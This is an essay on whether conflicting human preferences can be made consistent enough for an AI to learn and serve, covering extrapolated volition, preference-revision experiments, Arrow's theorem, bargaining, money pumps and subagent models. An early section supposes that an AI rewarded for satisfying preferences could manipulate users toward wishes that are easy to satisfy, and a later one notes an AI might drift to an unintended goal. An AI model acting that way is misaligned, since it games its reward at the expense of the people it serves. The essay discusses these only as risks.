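The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009) that part of this dispute is about the word "real". He compares two theories about a heavy drinker who says he wants to stop. On the naive theory, the drinker really wants to stop, but an unconscious force takes over his actions. On the cynical theory, he really wants to drink, and his conscious mind believes otherwise because the belief makes him look better. On both theories, his conscious mind determines what he says and his unconscious mind determines what he does. The theories differ only in which preference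 counts as real, so no experiment could decide between them.

Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it can be rational and moral, and because it has experiences. This seems to support dieting in the dieter's case and leaving in Simon's. But the conscious/unconscious division does not match the far/near one. The dieter consciously wants the cake and enjoys eating it, and Simon is at least as conscious of being in love as of his duty.

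*A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* raises a different doubt. If the unconscious mind uses the conscious mind to get what it wants, then the conscious mind's goals are like those of a subroutine, which we would not normally treat as the goals of the whole program. One reply is that only conscious beings matter morally, but this is an ethical view about whose wants count, and the drinker's behaviour can't confirm it.

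### When an AI can influence the answer

In *Humans are not agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines someone who does not want to live past a hundred but will want, every year, to live until the next. Together, the yearly wishes amount to a wish to live forever. Asking the person which wish should take priority may not resolve the conflict, because people often have no settled view on such questions and the way we ask can influence their answer.

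Suppose we decide which of two philosophers this person meets first. Professor R. T. Long would persuade them to follow their long-term preferences, and Paul Kurtz would persuade them to attend to their short-term ones. Whichever they meet first will convince them permanently. We can then follow their stated view about which desire should count, but we will have chosen that view by arranging the meeting.

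Armstrong points out that an AI would have many opportunities of this sort if it helped people while learning what they wanted. It could show the dieter an article about willpower or one about enjoying food without guilt. It could introduce Simon to a priest or to a couple who are happy in a mixed marriage. Their second-order desires might change, and the AI would then be following wishes it had helped to create. If its developers rewarded it for satisfying preferences, it might learn to encourage whichever ones were easiest to satisfy, and someone who has stopped dieting is much easier to please than someone who wants to lose weight.

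Armstrong's example exaggerates the danger in one way, because few people let a single conversation settle a question for life. But an assistant might talk to someone every day, and it can't always avoid influencing them. In the example, the person has to meet one of the philosophers first, just as a cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the counter.

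## Whether reflection makes desires consistent

The dieter may refuse cake on Friday and eat it on Saturday only because she has never thought the matter through. If she knew exactly what each slice would do to her health, and had unlimited time to think about it, she might reach one conclusion and keep to it on both days. An AI could then act on that conclusion without having to choose between her Friday and Saturday preferences.

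An idealised preference is what a person would want with more information, time and reflection. Such preferences might be a better guide than the ones people have now. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. An AI that optimises idealised preferences also needs them to be consistent, which is a further claim.

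### What a better-informed self would want

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. If the dieter's craving for cake faded once she had properly imagined its effects, she would no longer be conflicted. But both the craving and the wish to be healthy might survive. The test examines desires one at a time, so it does not guarantee that the remaining desires are consistent with each other.

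Peter Railton suggested in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. The theory uses what the informed self would want for the actual self, rather than what it would want for itself, because the two can differ, as when someone who knows every road doesn't need a map but would want their lost self to have one.

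Lonnie has a single goal, to feel better, and is wrong about how to reach it. Information resolves that kind of conflict, but it may not help with a conflict between two goals, such as SuperReasoner's choice between cake and fruit.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version of this hope in AI safety is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want under better conditions. One part of the proposal deals with what each person would want, and another combines those wants across people.

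Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is box A but his volition is box B. The AI would work out what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count it as part of Fred's volition. This gives authority to second-order desires, so it would probably also exclude Simon's love for his girlfriend from his volition if he wished to be free of it.

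Yudkowsky does not assume that the result will be consistent. He proposes measuring how far it falls short:

- Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

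The word "coherent" in the proposal's name refers to agreement between people. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly. It would weigh wishes by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might balance a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should probably stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not fill everyone's life with them. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop and ask its programmers, or shut down safely.

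A person whose wishes stayed muddled would therefore have less influence on that question, and other people's clearer wishes could settle it. An assistant with one user has no one else's wishes to draw on, so if the dieter's wishes are still muddled after every extrapolation, the assistant can only leave the question open.

### When people can revise their choices

Experimenters can show people an inconsistency in their choices and see how they respond, though they can't give anyone unlimited time and information. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of the Allais problem. They then showed those who had violated the independence axiom an argument for it, showed the others an argument against it, and asked everyone to choose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common choice.

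The sample was tiny and the gambles were hypothetical, but experimenters in Germany later got a similar result from 147 people with real money at stake. Of the 60 who had violated the condition, 32 respected it after reading the argument in its favour. But 33 of the 87 who had respected it now violated it, so the number of violators went from 60 to 61. At first, the violations went about equally in both directions, but afterwards 50 of the 61 went in the direction that Allais had defended as reasonable.

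In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found more support for the hope that reflection makes desires consistent. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules for choosing between gambles. For each rule, people could let it determine a future choice or make that choice themselves. On average, about 85% let the rule decide, compared with about 11% for deliberately absurd opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C instead of A". People then chose between gambles designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't adopted it, a difference that could easily be chance.

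Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their choices. People could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Across 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47%, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%. These percentages varied widely between rules.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
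|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A over B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Changing a prize that two gambles share should not change your choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the gamble with the better chance of reaching every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

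Some of these revisions may reflect a habit of obeying whatever rule is on the screen. When people adopted an absurd rule and then broke it, they changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time. An online version with 500 people tested only independence. Participants changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with independence and 31% of conflicts with its opposite.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They concluded that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the one about picking A from a larger set. Reflection might therefore make a person's ranking more consistent without giving them the kind of utility function an AI needs when outcomes are uncertain, because that also requires independence.

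Even the result for transitivity depends on the design. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the absurd rules had made the standard ones look better. They left out the absurd rules, tested four standard ones on 237 people, and let everyone revise everything, including choices that broke no rule. They also chose gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, both gambles pay €30 on 20 of 100 tickets, but one pays €9 on 42 tickets and the other on only 38. The second is plainly worse, but it pays €30 on 20 tickets where the better gamble pays nothing, so someone who would hate to miss that €30 might choose it deliberately.

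On average, 61% of people adopted each rule. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up adopting and following the rule, and as deliberate if the person kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. About 70% of the violations they could classify were deliberate. Deliberate violations clearly outnumbered mistakes for three of the rules, including transitivity.

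The two teams' results are compatible if reflection mainly removes inconsistencies that people see no reason for. The German results fit this too, since the violations that remained were mostly those with an argument behind them. If so, reflection may not resolve the conflicts that matter most to an assistant, because the dieter can give good reasons both for eating the cake and for refusing it.

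The gambles in these two experiments paid at most $30 or €60, people reconsidered them within an hour or two, and nobody had to revise a plan for their life. The rules also concern only the pattern of a person's choices, so Simon could satisfy all of them whether he left his girlfriend or stayed with her.

### Whether one adviser could compare whole lives

Even with unlimited time, a person might not be able to take in all the relevant information at once. Rosati (1995) examines the idea of a bird's-eye view from which someone could survey all their possible lives in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. That view would have to include how each life seems to the person living it. Simon would need to know what a life of obedience is like for the devout man he might become, and what a mixed marriage is like for the more sceptical man he might become instead. Those two men would notice and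 be moved by different things. It is hard to see how one adviser could have both characters, or which character the adviser should have when comparing the two lives.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. He thinks that some lives can be judged only from experience, and that experiencing one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. A person who has spent years among sceptics can't find out what it is like never to have doubted. Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and remembers them all at the end, but nobody knows how suddenly remembering thousands of lives would affect a person's judgement. Sobel also argues that the limits this theory removes help to shape how people value things.

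Rosati has a separate worry about the adviser's authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser transformed by all this experience might recommend a life that the actual person would not care about.

These objections are strongest for choices between whole lives and weak against small corrections, such as telling Fred which box holds the diamond. In Sobel's own example, someone who would love pineapple if they tried it only has to taste a slice to find out. The dieter's choice about cake falls in between. She has eaten cake and has probably been both healthier and less healthy than she is now, so she can compare the options fairly well, but she doesn't know from experience what being eighty is like, with or without heart disease.

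### When the order of arguments matters

Even someone who could take in every relevant argument might be like the person in Armstrong's example, whose view depends on which philosopher they meet first. Suppose Simon gives family duty a weight of 5 out of 10. One argument is that he owes his parents obedience because they gave up a great deal for him. It convinces anyone who gives duty a weight of at least 4, and raises that weight by 3. Another is that nobody can owe someone else their choice of partner. It convinces anyone who gives duty a weight of 6 or less, and lowers that weight by 3.

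If Simon hears the argument for obedience first, his weight rises to 8, and the argument for choosing freely no longer convinces him. If he hears the argument for choosing freely first, his weight falls to 2, and the argument for obedience doesn't convince him. In both cases he has considered the same arguments and no longer feels torn, but in one he leaves his girlfriend and in the other he marries her. What Simon would want after hearing every argument therefore depends on the order in which he hears them, so it is not a single preference.

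Learning facts in a different order need not change a person's conclusion. Suppose Simon thinks there is an even chance that most mixed marriages in his town last. One survey triples the odds that they do, and another, independent survey halves them. The odds end up at 1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5 to 1 whichever survey he reads first. Order matters when an argument changes the standard by which a person judges the next one.

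An AI could simulate every order in which a person might consider the arguments and keep only the conclusions common to all of them. This would take computing, since ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, but the greater difficulty is that few conclusions may be common to every order. Simon's two options would be unranked, as they were under Bernheim and Rangel's rule. But every order might lead him to reject a marriage to someone he dislikes. How much a person's conclusions depend on the order is an empirical question that the experiments with gambles did not test.

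Reflection also has to cover situations the person has never been in. Armstrong describes a well-off person who says that if they were poor, they would put saving before spending, but who would actually put spending first. More information would correct a factual error, such as expecting to consult a personal accountant while poor. But even after learning how they would behave, the well-off person might still think they ought to save, and their poorer self might resent having to live by that opinion.

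The poorer self's preferences are not an obvious alternative, because the person does not have them yet and may never. Those preferences could also depend on whether the money went on medical bills, alcohol or a bad investment. Armstrong suggests steering away from some situations where people's preferences are too unclear. That is sensible for exotic possibilities, such as imperfect computer copies of people, but most people can expect to grow old, and at thirty they don't know how they will weigh risk against comfort at eighty.

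### Consistency through simpler values

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a process he calls value systematisation, in which someone comes to treat the things they already value as special cases of something simpler and broader. Utilitarianism is a central example. A person might begin by caring about honesty, fairness and her family, and gradually come to believe that each matters only because it makes people happier. When these values conflict, or she faces a case she has never thought about, she can now decide by asking which option would produce the most happiness.

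Someone who makes her values consistent by adopting a simple principle may have to give up desires that don't fit it. Suppose a woman used to visit her sister on Sundays because they were sisters, but her new principle gives her a reason to go only if nobody else would gain more from her afternoon. If she still feels that she owes her sister the visit, she can keep this as an exception, which makes her values less simple, or dismiss it as a prejudice. Scientists face a similar choice when a few observations don't fit an elegant theory. But those observations may be measurement errors, and it isn't clear what her wish to see her sister would be mistaken about.

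Consistency does not require this sacrifice, since one utility function can cover honesty, fairness, happiness and sisters if the trade-offs between them are stable. A preference for simple principles is an additional taste, which people have to different degrees. An AI that extrapolated someone's values by looking for the simplest theory behind them would be applying that taste on their behalf. Ngo also worries that an AI that had learned many decent values might replace them with a simpler goal that nobody intended.

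### Starting from evolution instead

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online essay, objects that Yudkowsky's extrapolation is only loosely defined, and that nobody can tell whether it would converge or whether it could converge on only one result. As a different target for AI systems to learn, the essay defines human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. These include what individuals want for themselves and their relatives, and the compromises, such as a sense of fairness, that allow people to live in groups. The advantage of this definition is that scientists can study adaptations, although the essay acknowledges that many current theories about them are little more than plausible stories.

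According to the essay, evolved moral intuitions provide only an approximate, partial ranking of outcomes. Under these intuitions, killing everyone is clearly wrong, but it is much less clear how to balance individual freedom against the unity of a group. Many utility functions would fit them, so the proposal does not guarantee a single one, and the essay leaves the choice between them open.

This definition is of little help when the conflict is within one person, because it probably counts both Simon's love and his loyalty to his family as human values. One reader of the essay objected that ambition and dominance would count too, and that evolved values conflict with one another every day.

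An evolved origin does not justify a desire either. The essay does not claim that it does, because it describes what people value, not what they ought to value. But an AI that acts on the description has to treat those values as worth serving. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that an evolved origin counts against a value. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Moral beliefs may be in the same position if natural selection favoured them because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true.

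Such arguments are very controversial, and they don't apply equally to everything a person wants. They threaten Simon's belief that marrying outside his religion is wrong, if that belief is supposed to match a moral fact that holds whatever anyone thinks, but they don't threaten the dieter's liking for cake, which is not a belief. Dale and Saad similarly argue that learning where our table manners came from does not show that they are mistaken, because our attitudes make them correct.

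The essay returns to something like extrapolation when evolved desires, such as its main example, the desire for sugar, no longer suit the modern world. It suggests that the AI should then discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster, but perhaps only up to a certain distance. Any such limit needs a reason. Yudkowsky's short distance, a conclusion that the person would readily agree with once someone explained it, is a natural place to stop. But the dieter might readily agree with different conclusions on Friday and Saturday.

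## Combining conflicting desires into one ranking

If the dieter still wants both to eat the cake and to keep to her diet after thinking it over, an AI could try to combine the two desires into one ranking, as a committee combines its members' votes. Each member would be a subagent, meaning a part of the person modelled as if it had its own goals. But committees can decide by majority, add up scores, bargain or require everyone to agree, and the same desires can produce different rankings under different rules.

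### Majority votes among motives

Suppose someone with a free evening has three motives, and each motive ranks the options consistently:

- rest: sleep, then dinner with friends, then studying
- company: dinner, then studying, then sleep
- ambition: studying, then sleep, then dinner

As with the moody person's three rankings, majority votes between pairs of options produce a circle: sleep over dinner, dinner over studying, and studying over sleep. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for voters in 1785. The moody person had only one ranking at a time, but here all three motives are active at once, so the person's preferences are circular at a single moment.

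They could still decide by comparing two options, dropping the loser and comparing the winner with the remaining one. But as Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) point out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, the result depends on the order of the comparisons. A person who starts by comparing dinner with studying ends up going to bed, while one who starts by comparing sleep with studying ends up at dinner. An assistant that chose the order of its questions would in effect choose what the person does that evening.

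The problem is worse when options vary in several ways at once, such as bedtime, spending and time with friends. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that majority preferences then generally run in circles through nearly all the options, so a series of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other. If a person's motives combined by majority vote, an assistant could turn a good evening into a terrible one through a series of changes, each of which served most of those motives.

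Requiring a larger majority of features doesn't remove the problem. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone who compares options on twelve equally important features and chooses whichever is better on at least eleven. This rule can produce a circle among twelve options. Suppose their order from best to worst is 1 to 12 on the first feature, 2 to 12 and then 1 on the second, 3 to 12 and then 1 and 2 on the third, and so on. Option 1 beats option 2 on every feature except the second. In the same way, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, and so on up to 12, which beats 1.

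### May's marriage partners

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that we should expect people who judge options by many criteria to have circular preferences. In an informal experiment, he asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
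| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Each candidate beats one of the others on two of the three attributes. Seventeen students had circular preferences, and all 17 chose A over B, B over C and C over A, as they would if they picked whichever candidate was better on more attributes. Random answers would have produced circular preferences in about a quarter of the students (15 or 16), so the number alone is not remarkable. But random circles would go in either direction equally often, and the chance of all 17 going the same way would be 1 in 65,536.

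The other 45 students ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them in order of intelligence. May had also designed the candidates so that counting attributes would produce a circle. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Transitive mate preferences* (Wang, He and He, 2021), people chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners. Participants rarely showed circular preferences, and models that rule them out fitted most people best. Some people probably count attributes when they find them hard to weigh against each other, but counting isn't a good general model of how people choose.

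### Arrow's theorem within one person

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every alternative has some drawback. Suppose there are at least three options and each motive ranks all of them consistently. Arrow asked for a rule that meets three conditions:

1. It produces a complete and transitive overall ranking, whatever the motives' rankings are.
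2. If every motive ranks x above y, so does the overall ranking.
3. The overall ranking of x and y depends only on how each motive ranks x against y.

Only a dictatorship, in which one motive always prevails, meets all three conditions. Whenever that motive favours x over y, the person prefers x to y, whatever the other motives favour.

In 1986 the economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem about societies to a single person who judges options from several points of view. Under Arrow's conditions, such a person can be sure of a consistent overall ranking only if one point of view always wins.

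Dictatorship by one desire within a person is less objectionable than dictatorship by one person within a country, because overriding a desire does not wrong anybody. But it would still be an odd way to live. Someone whose desire for rest always took priority would give up any amount of company and achievement for a few more minutes in bed.

Dropping the third condition seems more reasonable, since it stops the rule from accounting for how strongly each motive favours an option. The desire for rest might barely favour dinner over studying, while ambition strongly favours studying. Economists are wary of comparing the strength of different people's preferences, but comparing motives within one person may be easier, especially if the brain weighs them on a common scale.

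### Adding scores or striking a bargain

Suppose the viewer can watch three episodes, one or none on Monday night, and each option has a score for each of two motives, entertainment and rest. An AI could add the scores or, following the mathematician John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, treat the motives as two parties negotiating a deal. Each party's fallback is what it gets if they fail to agree. Nash's solution is the option with the highest product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks.

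| Option | Entertainment, rest | Sum | Sum with entertainment doubled | Product, fallback (0, 0) | Product, fallback (5.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three episodes | 10, 1 | 11 | 21 | 10 | 4.5 |
| B: one episode | 6, 6 | 12 | 18 | 36 | 3 |
| C: none | 1, 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 | Worse than the fallback for entertainment |

With equal weights, watching one episode has the highest total score. Doubling the entertainment scores gives watching three episodes the highest total. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so the doubled scores still represent the same desire for entertainment.

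John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that weighted sums are hard to avoid. Suppose a person's overall ranking of gambles is by average utility, and so is the ranking based on each of their motives. If the overall ranking matches the motives' rankings whenever those all agree, then the person's utility is a weighted sum of the motives' utilities. The proof does not determine the weights.

One way to choose the units is to give each motive's worst option 0 and its best option 1. One episode then wins by 1.11 to 1 over either alternative. But suppose someone adds the option of spending the night in an airport, which scores 1 for entertainment and −10 for rest. The scale for rest now runs from −10 to 10, so the differences in rest between the original three options shrink. Three episodes now beat one by 1.55 to 1.36, even though nobody would choose the airport.

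Nash's method depends on the fallback but not on the units. Doubling the entertainment scores doubles every product, so one episode still wins when the fallback is (0, 0). Suppose the fallback is instead that the viewer dozes in front of the television while episodes play automatically, which is worth 5.5 for entertainment and 0 for rest. One episode is then only half a point better than the fallback for entertainment, so among these three options the method picks three episodes. A streaming service could cause this change by turning on autoplay, without affecting what either motive favours.

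To combine a person's conflicting motives, an AI could add up scores for each motive, which requires a common unit, or model the motives as parties to a bargain, which requires a fallback if there is no agreement. When two people fail to agree on a sale, each keeps what they had before, but it is much less clear what the fallback would be for motives within one person. Psychology may not supply either the unit or the fallback.

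### The money-pump argument

If combining desires is so difficult, one might ask why a person's preferences need to be consistent at all. The traditional answer is that a trader could exploit anyone whose preferences are not. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends arguments of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). For circular preferences, the premises are roughly these:

1. A person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
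2. Someone who prefers one thing to another will pay at least a small amount to get it.
3. At each choice, only the outcomes the person can still reach matter.
4. The person knows in advance every offer they will receive.
5. If preferences lead a person to pay for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing all this, those preferences are irrational.

Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 (A), but could instead take an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C because each time she gets more prestige for only slightly less money, but she prefers C to A because it pays much more. A corrupt dean charges her $20 to move from A to C, $20 to move from C to B, and $20 to move from B back to A, so she ends up with the job she started with and $60 less.

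This version fails if she knows all the offers in advance. She can see that moving to B will end with her paying to return to A, so she stops at C, which she prefers to A with less money. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to confirm A and end the discussion. If she refuses, he will offer her B, and if she refuses that, she can choose between C and A. She knows she would choose C at the end, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with B, and she prefers A minus $20 to B, so she pays. She could have kept A for free by refusing both offers and choosing A at the end.

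This is a strong argument that circular preferences are a defect, but she can't tell from it which of the three preferences to change. Some theorists also reject the conclusion. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn thinks reasonable people sometimes have circular preferences, and gives an example with four equally likely states of the world.

| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
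| First | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Second | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Third | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Fourth | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

Each bet pays more than the one below it in three of the four states, and the fourth likewise pays more than the first. Someone who always switches to the bet that is more likely to pay more will therefore end up back at the bet they started with. But all four bets offer the same prizes with the same odds, so anyone who pays to swap one for another gains nothing.

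### A committee that must agree

A person whose preferences have gaps but no circles is harder to exploit. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a committee choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. The committee agrees to a swap only if no member loses by it and at least one gains. It will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both, but it will never swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse, so its preferences are incomplete.

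No series of swaps can leave this committee with a worse version of what it had at the start, because it accepts no swap that makes a member worse off. Wentworth argues that any preferences without circles can be modelled as a committee like this, if it has enough members. He suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee, which would explain why people often stick with what they have. One example may be the students who asked far more for a mug they owned than others thought it was worth.

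The model explains reluctance to change better than it explains temptation. If the dieter's concern for her health could veto any change, she would never go from no cake to cake. One reader of the essay suggested that groups of subagents compete for control in people who struggle with self-control, instead of needing to agree. Another replied that only subagents strong enough to block a decision count as members. That would fit the dieter if her concern for her health were too weak to block the cake on Saturday, but the model then needs a theory of what makes a motive strong.

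### Whether gaps can be exploited

Many AI safety researchers have claimed that theorems rule out such gaps in a capable agent's preferences. They say an agent that doesn't maximise average utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, which is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention losses. The "Dutch book" arguments, about bets that guarantee a loss, restrict people's beliefs about probabilities but not their preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

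Thornley's example of a gap is a person who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. A trader might persuade this person to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, leaving them a dollar poorer. But their preferences don't require them to make both swaps. They could follow a rule never to accept anything worse than an option they have turned down. Once they had given up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone. Thornley argues that someone who has transitive preferences and knows what offers are coming can always follow this rule without acting against a preference, and that the rule protects them from every money pump that relies on gaps.

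One critic replied with a theorem showing that an agent nobody can money-pump has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that an agent without circular preferences may still lack a utility function. The critic agreed that there are no coherence theorems by Thornley's definition, but found the definition odd, because people who describe a theorem in ordinary English rarely list all its assumptions. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely, proves that it is false in general, and looks for variations that might be true.

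Gustafsson's book goes further than the critic and argues that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence. Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about premise 3. If only the outcomes a person can still reach matter, someone who once had the egg and the dollar has no reason to refuse when offered the egg for the album. Gustafsson thinks that sticking to a plan to escape money pumps creates other problems, but premise 3 still seems too strong here. Someone who turned down $100 for a ring would be sensible to remember that when a buyer offers $90, and an AI could easily remember it too. According to Thornley, the dispute matters a lot because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions assume that preferences are complete.

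Wentworth changed his mind for a different reason. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he argues that committee members can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. In his example, two people, David and John, share a pizza.

| Topping | David's score | John's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose that on half of their evenings John and David have mushroom pizza and are offered anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so David averages 2 points and John 1.5. If they agree to give up these vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2. This also fills the gaps in their joint preferences, which now rank pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom.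 If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can choose at random which swaps to allow, with the odds set so that both still gain.

This works for two people who expect the same offers and keep their promises. It is harder to apply within one person because nothing enforces a contract between motives. A desire for entertainment that gives up its veto on Sunday can take the veto back at midnight on Monday, as in Ainslie's bargains between successive selves. The argument also assumes that committee members plan ahead when they make the contract but not when they consider each swap, which Wentworth acknowledges is strange. If pepperoni reliably followed anchovy on the same evening, a committee that looked ahead could accept both swaps without a contract.

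### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a way to build a utility function for a person despite these problems. He discusses it in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). An AI would first identify partial preferences, his term for judgements people make within a small mental model of the world. For example, someone planning to see a film might imagine going with a friend and going alone, and prefer to go with the friend. That judgement is clear, but it doesn't apply to most other situations. The AI would then combine many such judgements into one utility function.

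Armstrong's default is to add together preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. He expects this to settle most contradictions, because few human preferences are exact opposites. He thinks preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, are more fragile. The AI would combine these more gradually so that the person doesn't lose too much of any one. People's preferences about their own preferences could override these defaults, but the process would always produce an answer.

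Someone has to decide which default applies, and that can change the result. Suppose the scores for the viewer's Monday night are in the units that double entertainment. Adding the scores ranks three episodes first. A more gradual method might add their square roots, which penalises leaving any preference with very little, and this ranks one episode first, by 5.9 to 5.5. It is not obvious whether the viewer's wish to be someone who looks after their health is a preference about the world or about their identity.

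Armstrong accepts that any method has to make many choices like this, and tries to write them down so that others can examine them. He aims for an adequate result, not an ideal one, and says that if a small change to the method would lead to disaster, something is wrong with the whole approach. He is also wary of searching for values that a person who held them would endorse, because the search could end far from what the person originally wanted. He prefers to stay close to the person's existing preferences, except those that depend on factual mistakes.

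This makes the project more modest than Yudkowsky's extrapolation and easier to criticise in detail. But Simon could reasonably object to a default that happened to favour his family over his girlfriend. Armstrong's method could account for that objection only if it gave weight to Simon's views about his own preferences, and someone would also have to choose how much weight to give them.

### Whether motives are agents

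All these methods treat parts of a person as if they had goals. Foxall (2016), in *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems*, argues that a person's competing interests are not agents and cannot have utility functions. In his example, which resembles that of the late-night viewer, someone reads the television listings at breakfast and resolves not to watch anything, but watches in the evening. In Foxall's view, this is one person who has faced two situations and changed his preferences, and he has only one utility function at any moment because he can do only one thing at a time.

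Foxall adds that if the morning and evening selves were really separate people, neither would be bound by the other's decisions, and it would be hard to explain why the person feels torn. This is a good objection to taking subagents literally, but a weaker one to using scores to keep track of what a person cares about. For example, we don't have to treat looks and wealth as agents to explain how May's students could choose in a circle.

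If Foxall is right, though, there is less reason to divide the evening evenly between entertainment and rest. Equal weights and Nash bargaining are attractive in disputes between people because each person has a claim to fair treatment. A craving for another episode has no such claim, so an AI would need some other reason to give it the same weight as the desire to rest.

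## What an AI can infer about desires from behaviour

An AI has to find out what the dieter's desires are before it can weigh them against each other, and her behaviour is the most plentiful evidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a machine learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that start with an agent's behaviour and look for the reward function, in order to infer what the agent is trying to achieve. A machine that had worked out what a driver wanted could find a better route, whereas one that merely copied the driver would repeat the driver's mistakes and be lost in a new city.

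Many of these methods assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(value). For two options, reward models use the same formula. If the dieter eats cake at nine parties out of ten, a program that assumes this will infer that she values eating cake ln 9, or about 2.2 points, more than refusing it, and that her one refusal was a mistake. If eating the cake was the mistake, the program has her preferences backwards, and data from a hundred more parties like these will only make it more confident.

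### Many goals fit the same behaviour

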